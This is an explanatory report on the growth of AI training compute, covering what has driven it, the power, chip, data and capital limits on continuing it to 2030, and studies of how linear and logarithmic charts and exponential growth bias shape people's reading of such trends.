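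By a rough calculation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could complete about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly that year between serving users and research and development, which leaves 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for research and development. If the largest training run grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026. To stay on that trend with the chips it already had, OpenAI would have had to give almost all of its research capacity to one run for three months. In 2024 it used most of that capacity for experiments and only a minority for final training runs. But OpenAI had committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute in 2026, so a run of that size may well have been possible.

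## What has driven the growth, and how long can it last?

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, faster chips, a larger share of each chip's speed, or more time. Training compute is the product of these four quantities, so their growth factors multiply. Suppose that in one year the number of chips doubles, each chip becomes 1.5× as fast, and the run lasts 1.2× as long. If the share of chip speed used stays the same, training compute grows 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6×. Training compute can therefore grow very fast even when no single component does. Its growth slows when one component stops growing, unless another speeds up.

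### The components since 2018

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each component, using models that were among the ten largest of their time from 2018 onwards.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |
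| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth factors, because the logarithms add up when the factors multiply.

The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× Epoch AI measured directly. Missing data explain most of the gap. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the training time for others, so each trend covers a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year.

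Epoch AI left out utilisation because only 22 models had an estimate. Among those models, it rose about 1.1× a year. Utilisation can't contribute much in the long run, because a developer that already gets 40% of its hardware's peak speed can improve by at most a factor of 2.5.

The number of chips contributed most to the growth in training compute. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, an increase of about 1.5× a year. Among the five largest models rather than the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth in compute.

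*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems from 2019 to early 2025. The speed of the ten leading systems grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips.

Computer speed grew 2.5× a year and training time 1.4×, which multiply to only 3.5×. That again looks too low, but the 2.5× includes government and university machines and counts only 16-bit arithmetic. For company machines, each rated at its fastest number format, the researchers found growth of 3.0× a year, which gives 4.2× when multiplied by the growth in training time. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the close match is partly luck.

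### Moore's law and the decades before 2010

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, which is now known as Moore's law. It describes what the industry achieved and is not a physical law. More transistors let a chip do more arithmetic at once, and for decades smaller transistors also switched faster.

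Doubling every two years is growth of 1.41× a year, close to the 1.5× annual growth in training compute before 2010. Better chips could therefore account for nearly all of that growth. Nobody seems to have split it into components as Epoch AI did for the recent data, and doing so would be hard with only 19 systems over six decades.

Since 2018 the speed per chip has grown 1.41× a year, exactly the rate of Moore's law. The match is something of a coincidence, because AI chips also gained speed from circuits specialised for multiplying matrices and from lower-precision arithmetic. Still, it suggests that faster chips aren't the main reason training compute now grows so much faster than before 2010. Developers have also spent money to buy more chips and run them for longer, which together multiplies training compute by about another 2.6 each year.

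### What the growth costs

Training costs rise more slowly than training compute because each dollar buys more computation every year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, after inflation. These figures are consistent with training compute growing 5× a year, since 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4.

Epoch AI's dashboard lists the 3.5× figure without a published method, so the agreement shouldn't count for much. Performance per dollar has also risen in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

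Other estimates of cost growth are lower. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9× a year, from about $200 million for the top machine in 2019 to $7 billion for Colossus. They cite an earlier estimate that total training costs grew 2.4× a year (interval 2.0 to 2.9). Training costs can grow faster than hardware costs because longer runs use the same machine for more of its life, and because developers spend increasing amounts on research staff.

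The difference between these rates compounds within a few years. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $8 billion in five years if costs grew 2.4× a year, and $53 billion if they grew 3.5× a year.

### Run length

Training time will probably be the first component to stop growing, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Epoch AI found that training time for the five largest language models at any given time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5).

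The reason is that a developer who wants the best possible model by a given date has to choose when to start. An early start leaves more time to train, but a late start allows better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*, and that the run keeps whatever it started with. A run of length *T* that ends on the chosen date then achieves a result proportional to

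*T* × e^(−*rT*)

which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35× a year in performance per dollar and that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, meaning that a fixed level of performance needs a third as much compute each year. Then *r* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year, and 1/*r* is 0.71 of a year, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI also puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Llama 3.1 405B trained for about 78 days in 2024. If run length grew 1.4× a year from there, it would reach 8.6 months in early 2028.

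The limit on run length is soft. A developer can train for a year, and may do so if chips are scarce, but would usually get a better model by starting later. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. To stay at 5×, developers would have to increase their number of chips by an extra factor of 1.4 each year.

### Can scaling continue to 2030?

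Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) is the most detailed study of the physical limits. It estimates how much of each input would exist in 2030, how much one developer could get, and how large a training run that would allow.

| Constraint | What one training run could use in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
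| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Latency is the unavoidable delay as data pass through a model's layers and between chips. It sets a minimum time for each training step, so a fixed training time limits the number of steps.

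The researchers concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. They thought power would most likely be the first constraint to limit growth, followed by chips. They got the same figure by starting from the largest runs of the time, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and extending the trend of 4× a year for six years.

The trend has moved up since this study, which people often cite as showing that it can last until 2030. Less than a year later, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as those runs. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 4× a year would reach the study's central estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, and growth of 5× a year would reach it in spring 2029. By July 2030, the faster rate would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is eight times the central estimate and close to the top of the study's range for power.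 The study therefore supports continued growth for several years, but it doesn't comfortably support 5× a year through 2030.

Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also concludes that growth will probably continue to 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons the trend might change are a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is developed, such as AI systems automating much of the research.

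### Electric power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 16,000 of them need 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

- chips that do 4× as much computation per watt
- 8-bit arithmetic, for a further 2×
- training runs that last 3× as long

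Together these cut the power requirement 24-fold, to about 200 times that of training Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 6 GW. All US data centres combined drew around 20 GW on average in 2024, mostly for work unrelated to AI.

Later estimates are similar or higher. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if their trend continued, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. It estimated that all US AI data centres combined had a capacity of about 5 GW at the time.

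Connecting power plants to the grid can take longer than building them. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Developers can get around a local power shortage by splitting a training run between sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra.

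There is little sign so far that limits on power have slowed construction. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The largest data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million and a power capacity approaching 1 GW. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The planned sites would still have to get several times larger by 2030 to reach 6 to 9 GW.

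### Chip production

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI's median projection in 2024 was that about 100 million would be available to a single run, roughly five times as many as this one would need.

The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year and chips to get 44% faster each year. Combined, these rates would increase new computing capacity by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

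So far the projection has held up well. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI says hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited production in 2025, according to a March 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

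AI chip sales have grown sharply in two years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million.

### Training data

Data grow more slowly than compute because developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together. A common rule, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. With *D* tokens, the model then has *D*/20 parameters, so:

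training compute ≈ 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

Five times as much compute therefore needs only about 2.2 times as much data.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, or about 30 times the size of the largest known training datasets. For that many tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 8 × 10²⁸. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that figure around September 2028.

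Developers can also use data other than web text. Epoch AI thought images and video might contribute about as much as text. Developers can also train on the same data several times, or have existing models write new training material. By a rough estimate, producing this synthetic data would take as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It also risks model collapse, in which models get worse from training on too much of other models' output.

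Data are the most uncertain constraint in the study, and Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimates. The newer kind of post-training relies heavily on answers the models generate themselves, so a shortage of human text may matter less than it seemed to in 2024.

### Capital

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and left open whether anyone would pay that much. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend to 2030 and projected that the leading supercomputer would cost $200 billion in hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building and its power and cooling systems.

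Companies have since shown they are willing to spend on this scale. Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

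But the companies that pay for most of the construction are running out of spare income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Past that point, they can keep increasing spending only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings. That makes the growth of training compute depend much more on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

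### When training runs outgrow the supply of chips

If frontier runs grow 5× a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of each year's new capacity doubles every year. Its share of all chips in operation eventually doubles every year too, because total capacity comes to grow at the same rate as new capacity. This trend has to end, and Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 help show when.

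Besides OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million at that point, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

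If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2025 would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation completes 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run would have needed about 360,000 H100s. That was 21% of OpenAI's capacity and 2.3% of the 16 million. A run three times as long would have needed a third as many chips.

| End of year | Share of the world's AI chips for a 90-day run | Share for a 270-day run |
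|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 9% | 3% |
| 2028 | 18% | 6% |
| 2029 | 36% | 12% |
| 2030 | 73% | 24% |
| 2031 | more than all of them | 49% |

OpenAI's chips were about 11% of the 16 million. If a developer kept that share and put every chip it had into one run, it would have too few chips to keep up with the trend from spring 2028 for a 90-day run, or from late 2029 for a 270-day run. No developer could use all its chips this way for long, since it also has to serve users and run experiments. If it used half its chips, roughly the share that OpenAI gave to research and development in 2025, each date would come a year earlier.

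Developers can delay the limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as they have been doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Even a large shift of this kind would delay the limit only slightly. If a single developer held 40% of the world's chips and gave half of them to one run, training compute growing 5× a year would exceed that supply in early 2029 for a 90-day run, or in autumn 2030 for a 270-day run. The supply could also grow somewhat faster than assumed, since Epoch AI put growth in the total stock at 3.3× a year since 2022. But each year of growth at 3× instead of 2.5× delays the limit by only about three months. So growth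 of 5× a year will probably have to end between 2028 and 2030, unless chip production speeds up a great deal.

For new computing capacity to keep growing even 4× a year while performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's world output. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

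If the largest runs could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips, at 2.5× a year, training compute would double every nine months instead of every five. AI would still progress, because developers could improve their methods and train new models. If spending on chips stopped growing, new capacity would eventually grow only as fast as performance per dollar, at about 1.5× a year, which is roughly how fast training compute grew before 2010.

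## What does a linear chart hide, and what does a logarithmic chart hide?

A one-metre-high chart of training compute could have a linear axis, from zero to Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a logarithmic axis, from 1 to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the logarithmic axis, each of the 27 factors of ten takes up 3.7 centimetres.

| System | Year | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
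| Mark I Perceptron | 1957 | 10⁻²¹ metres | 22 cm |
| NetTalk | 1987 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 39 cm |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 nanometre | 65 cm |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 4 micrometres | 79 cm |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.6 mm | 87 cm |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 cm | 94 cm |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 100 cm | 99 cm |

On the linear chart, AlphaGo Lee's height is about half the width of a red blood cell, and AlexNet's is about half the width of a strand of DNA. The Perceptron's is roughly a millionth the width of a proton.

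### What the linear chart hides

On the linear chart, a line half a millimetre thick covers 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took only slightly more than that, and nearly all earlier systems took less, so the first six decades of the series look like zero.

The linear chart also hides the change of pace around 2010. Following the trend of 4.4× a year back from Grok 4 gives a height of about 0.1 nanometres at the start of 2010, roughly the size of an atom. The chart would look the same whether training compute had been flat until then or had grown 4.4× a year since 1956. The change is easy to see on the logarithmic chart, where the trend rises about 0.65 centimetres a year before 2010 and 2.4 centimetres a year afterwards.

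The linear chart also seems to show a sudden take-off, but the date of the take-off depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, then *n* years before the end of the chart it stands at

1 / *g*ⁿ

of its final height. The calendar year doesn't appear in this formula. At 4.4× a year, the curve passes 1% of its final height about three years before the end, whenever the end is. A chart that ends with Grok 4 appears to take off in mid-2022. One that ends with GPT-3 appears to take off in 2017, with AlphaGo Lee at 6 millimetres. If the trend continued to July 2030 and somebody redrew the chart then, Grok 4 would stand at 0.6 millimetres, where GPT-3 stands now, and the take-off would seem to have begun in 2027.

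On a linear axis, exponential growth seems slow at first, looks more like a quadratic curve in the middle, and becomes recognizable as exponential only late, according to *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024).

The linear chart does show amounts accurately, though. The step from GPT-4 to Grok 4 takes up 96 of its 100 centimetres because training Grok 4 took that much more computation. Anyone who has to supply the electricity or the chips needs to know this difference.

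### What the logarithmic chart hides

On the logarithmic chart, the same step from GPT-4 to Grok 4 takes up 5 centimetres, while the step from the Perceptron to NetTalk takes up 17. But an RTX 3090 graphics card could do the extra computation for NetTalk in under a millisecond, and would need more than 400,000 years to do the extra computation for Grok 4.

A logarithmic chart also hides costs. Epoch AI's estimates of 5× a year for compute and 3.5× a year for training costs imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about six. If a run costs $100 million, the run 11 centimetres higher on the chart costs about $22 billion. The line is equally steep throughout, so it doesn't show that the last few centimetres would cost more than the first.

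A logarithmic chart also makes errors in the estimates look small. A factor of two takes up 1.1 centimetres on the one-metre chart and about a millimetre on a chart of ordinary size, which may be less than the width of a system's dot. The error band around GPT-4's estimate is a factor of 31 in each direction. This takes up only 5.5 centimetres each way on the one-metre chart, though the top of the band is above the estimate for Grok 4.

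A bend in the line can matter long before it is obvious. Suppose that growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, as it might if training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. After one year, the largest run would be half as large as the old trend predicted, or 1.1 centimetres below the old line. That is well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for even a "Confident" estimate. The shortfall would take 19 months to reach a factor of 3. After five years it would be 32-fold, but still less than 6 centimetres on the chart. Averaging over many systems would reveal the slowdown sooner, if developers disclosed enough about them.

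The apparent steepness of the line also depends on where the axis starts. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so whoever draws the chart has to pick a lowest value. If the axis started at 10¹⁵ FLOP instead of 1, each factor of ten would take up 8.3 centimetres, and the same growth would look more than twice as steep.

Robinson and her colleagues tested how well people notice differences in curvature. They showed 311 people sets of 20 small charts, each with 50 points rising from about 10 to about 100. In each set, 19 charts came from the same exponential model and one had a different curvature. People picked out the odd chart in 65.3% of trials with logarithmic axes and 47% of trials with linear ones. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, but in the worst case on a linear axis, people were right only 3.3% of the time.

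The linear axis did better in one case, when a moderately curved chart was hidden among nearly straight ones. On the logarithmic axis, the odd chart was nearly straight and the others were curved. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people spot a curve among lines more easily than a line among curves. This favours logarithmic axes for spotting a slowdown in training compute, which would bend an otherwise straight line. But the experiment's data covered a single factor of ten, and the same bend would be much flatter on an axis that covers 27 factors of ten.

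### Forecasting from each kind of chart

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, studied what happens when an early curve shares an axis with a much larger one. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of outbreaks of five imaginary viruses and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000.

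Each volunteer saw every outbreak on four charts, which combined a linear or logarithmic axis with an upper limit of 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The shorter axis fitted the data up to day 20. The longer one imitated charts that also show a more advanced epidemic, such as newspaper charts of British COVID-19 cases next to Italy's.

The volunteers underestimated growth most on the linear axis that ran to 10,000, where the visible curve filled at most the lowest tenth of the chart. They did much better on the logarithmic axes, where their forecasts for the slowest virus were about right. The length of a logarithmic axis made no difference.

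The logarithmic axis wasn't always better, however. For the two slower viruses, with average growth of 31% and 34% a day, it gave better forecasts whatever the length of the axis. For the three faster ones, at 36% to 38%, the long linear axis did worst and the other three charts did about equally well, with one exception. A linear axis that fits the data may therefore be good enough in some cases. But a linear chart of training compute since 1956 can't fit the early data, because everything up to GPT-3 lies in the lowest thousandth of the chart.

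Growth in the imaginary outbreaks also slowed, from 100% a day at the start to between 22% and 29% at the end, so the curves bent downwards even on a logarithmic axis. Anyone who extended the latest slope in a straight line would have forecast too much. The forecasts on logarithmic axes may therefore have been accurate partly because this error cancelled out a tendency to forecast too little.

In a larger experiment that separated several possible causes, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied the type of axis, the amount of random scatter in the points, and whether people answered by pointing to a position on the chart or giving a number.

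People extended linear trends accurately. They underestimated exponential trends when the data points were scattered, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number, so the error isn't just a difficulty with large numbers. The underestimation was smaller when the axis was logarithmic or when the data formed a clean curve. It was also smaller among people who knew more mathematics.

The researchers attribute the underestimation to people sometimes mistaking a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one. Suppose a quantity doubles at each step and has just gone from 8 to 16 to 32. A quadratic curve through those three points continues to 56, 88 and 128, while the doubling quantity reaches 64, 128 and 256. The quadratic forecast is only 12.5% too low after one step, but 50% too low after three. When the points are scattered, it is hard to tell from recent data which curve they follow.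 Data on training compute are very scattered, so this error seems a real risk for anyone who looks at them on a linear axis.

### Reading the past from each kind of chart

In other experiments, however, people did better with linear axes. For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April.

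*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), a blog post about the experiment, reports that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For a similar question about an invented infection, the regression in the paper implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group were correct. The logarithmic group did worse on both questions than if they had tossed a coin, which suggests that people consistently misread the logarithmic axis. They saw the curve flatten and concluded that fewer people were dying, when only the percentage growth had fallen. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

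The linear group also made better forecasts. The researchers asked for the total number of deaths a week later, which turned out to be 54,256. Both groups overestimated it on average. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429, or 17% too high, and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, or 31% too high. The regression implies that even in the linear group, about 53% of forecasts fell outside the range the researchers considered reasonable, compared with 64% in the logarithmic group.

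*Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) also found that people forecast COVID-19 less accurately from logarithmic graphs. Education reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Even specialists tend to read logarithmic axes as if they were linear, according to a 2018 survey of ecologists by Menge and colleagues that Robinson and colleagues cite.

### Why the experiments disagree

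The experiments set different tasks, which is part of the answer. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a study from Vilnius University, tested both reading and forecasting with the same data. Each student saw fictional COVID-19 figures for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland on only one type of axis, and the researchers analysed 95 sets of answers.

| Question | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
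|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow more like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students described the data better with the linear axis, but the logarithmic axis made it easier to recognise which path an early outbreak was on. Their mistakes on the logarithmic axis came from reading it as if it were linear. In the question about day 6, the point lay halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis multiply the value by equal factors, so the point was at about 316 and the correct option was 300, but many students chose 500. Computer science students did not do reliably better than language students on any question.

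The students also had to forecast the number of new Czech cases on day 10, which was 640. With the linear axis, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer science students guessed 414, both too low. With the logarithmic axis, both groups guessed too high, as did the logarithmic group in the study by Romano and colleagues.

Students did better after a short lesson on two slides. Among computer science students with a logarithmic axis, correct answers to the question about day 6 rose from 35% to 89%, but among language students they rose only from 50% to 58%. With the linear axis, correct answers about the Czech Republic's future path rose from 61% to 93%. However, the students answered the same questions about the same data both times, and no group retook the test without a lesson. Some of the improvement may have come from a second, more careful look, as the researchers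 acknowledge.

The difference between reading and forecasting can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Romano and colleagues found that a linear axis was better for forecasting too. This is probably partly because their forecast covered much less growth. US deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 during the forecast week, a factor of 1.39, or about 5% a day. In the experiment by Hutzler and colleagues, cases grew at least sevenfold over the ten-day forecast period.

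Extending the latest slope of a linear chart underestimates exponential growth, and the error is larger when growth is faster. At a steady 5% a day, the forecast for a week ahead is only about 4% too low. At 22% a day, the forecast for ten days ahead is about 60% too low. Training compute resembles the faster case. At 5× a year, the forecast is 48% too low after one year and 83% after two. The evidence for logarithmic axes therefore seems more relevant to forecasts of training compute than the evidence against them.

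The design of the graphs may have contributed as well. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) objected that the logarithmic axis in the experiment by Romano and colleagues started at 0.1, which wastes a factor of ten on values below one death. A reader of the researchers' blog post pointed out that the axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, the range that mattered most. The reader added that the questions were all about changes over a single week, which suits a linear graph. The researchers acknowledged in reply that people might do better with other questions or a better logarithmic graph. They had chosen this graph because it came from a widely used website.

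### Whether the axis changes opinions

Romano and colleagues also report that the type of axis changed people's attitudes. People who saw the linear chart worried more about the health crisis than those who saw the logarithmic one, and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for longer. But they were less supportive of closing those businesses and expected to wear masks less often.

The results on attitudes are weaker than those on comprehension. Without adjustment, none of the differences in attitude between the two groups was significant at the 5% level, and only the difference in worry came close (p = 0.08). The others became significant only when the researchers adjusted for further answers, including whether people had understood the graph. The type of axis had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the experiment has changed can create a difference that isn't there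 in the randomly assigned groups.

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 and found that the type of axis made essentially no difference to support for staying at home, or to when people expected to return to work. A third group that saw no graph gave the same answers. However, 54% of respondents already gave the highest possible score for support, and most had probably seen many such graphs before. The survey didn't test whether people understood the graphs, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that people misread logarithmic axes.

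Ryan and Evers, however, found that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less willing to support or take action against it, so the evidence on attitudes is mixed. Even a clear effect might not apply to AI, because people heard about the pandemic every day in 2020, while most people have probably never seen a chart of training compute.

### Alternatives to choosing one axis

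None of the pandemic experiments used an axis that covered close to 27 factors of ten. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) deals more directly with large ranges and compared five chart designs, with 26 or 27 people using each. People estimated ratios more accurately with two designs made for large ranges than with the logarithmic axis, and they may also have been more confident. The groups were small, and estimating the ratio of two values is a different task from extending a trend.

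A simpler option is to print both charts. Romano and colleagues recommend the linear graph as the default, but suggest in their blog post that the media should at least show both. They considered adding a group that saw both graphs, but chose to have larger groups instead. They suspected that people shown both would rely on the linear one, but did not test this.

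## Do people underestimate exponential growth?

People also misjudge exponential growth when no chart is involved. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, describe the evidence as wide and robust. Most experiments do find underestimation, but its size varies a great deal, and some ways of asking the question make it nearly disappear.

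### The pollution experiment

The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. They gave people an index of air pollution for each year from 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148), either as numbers or as a graph. Some participants predicted the index for 1979, and others estimated when pollution would reach a certain level.

Each value is about 2.7 times the one before. (The series consists of the powers of *e*, or 2.718, rounded to whole numbers.) Five more years at this pace multiply the index by 2.718⁵, or about 148, so the value for 1979 is:

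148 × 148 ≈ 22,000

According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it, which for the 1979 forecast is 2,200. The index rose by 93 in the last year shown, so someone who added 93 a year would have predicted 613.

### A formula for the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised people's answers with a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write as:

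*b*(*t*) = *ακ*(1 + *ρ*)^(*βt*)

Here *κ* is the starting value, *ρ* is the growth rate per period and *t* is the number of periods, so the true value is *κ*(1 + *ρ*)^*t*. The value a person expects is *b*(*t*), which also depends on two numbers that describe the person. *α*, which is at least 1, multiplies the whole estimate, and *β*, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies the exponent. Someone with *α* = *β* = 1 makes no error, while someone with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 expects ten years to bring as much growth as five years really do. The formula only describes people's answers and doesn't assume that anyone calculates this way.

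The table shows how much growth people would expect over ten periods with *α* = 1.

| *β* | Growth of 9% per period | Doubling each period | Growth of 5× per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.4× | 1,024× | 9.8 million× |
| 0.8 | 2.0× | 256× | 390,000× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 32× | 3,125× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 4× | 25× |

Because *β* is in the exponent, the error also compounds. If a quantity doubles each period, a person with *β* = 0.5 underestimates it by a factor of 32 after ten periods and 1,024 after twenty. The error is also larger when growth is faster. At 9% per period, even a *β* of 0.2 gives an estimate of only half the true value.

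In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) estimated that *β* was typically below 0.2 in the pollution experiment and *α* was 1 or slightly above. Starting from the last value shown, a *β* of 0.2 gives a forecast of about 400 for 1979, lower than if 93 were added each year. As their title indicates, people did no better when they saw more of the series, so a longer record of a trend may not improve intuitive forecasts.

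The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, found several problems with this formula. It implies that people misjudge growth even over a single period, before any compounding. For example, a person with *β* = 0.5 who is told that a quantity will double next year would expect it to grow by a factor of only 1.41. The formula also can't describe someone who ignores compounding completely and expects linear growth.

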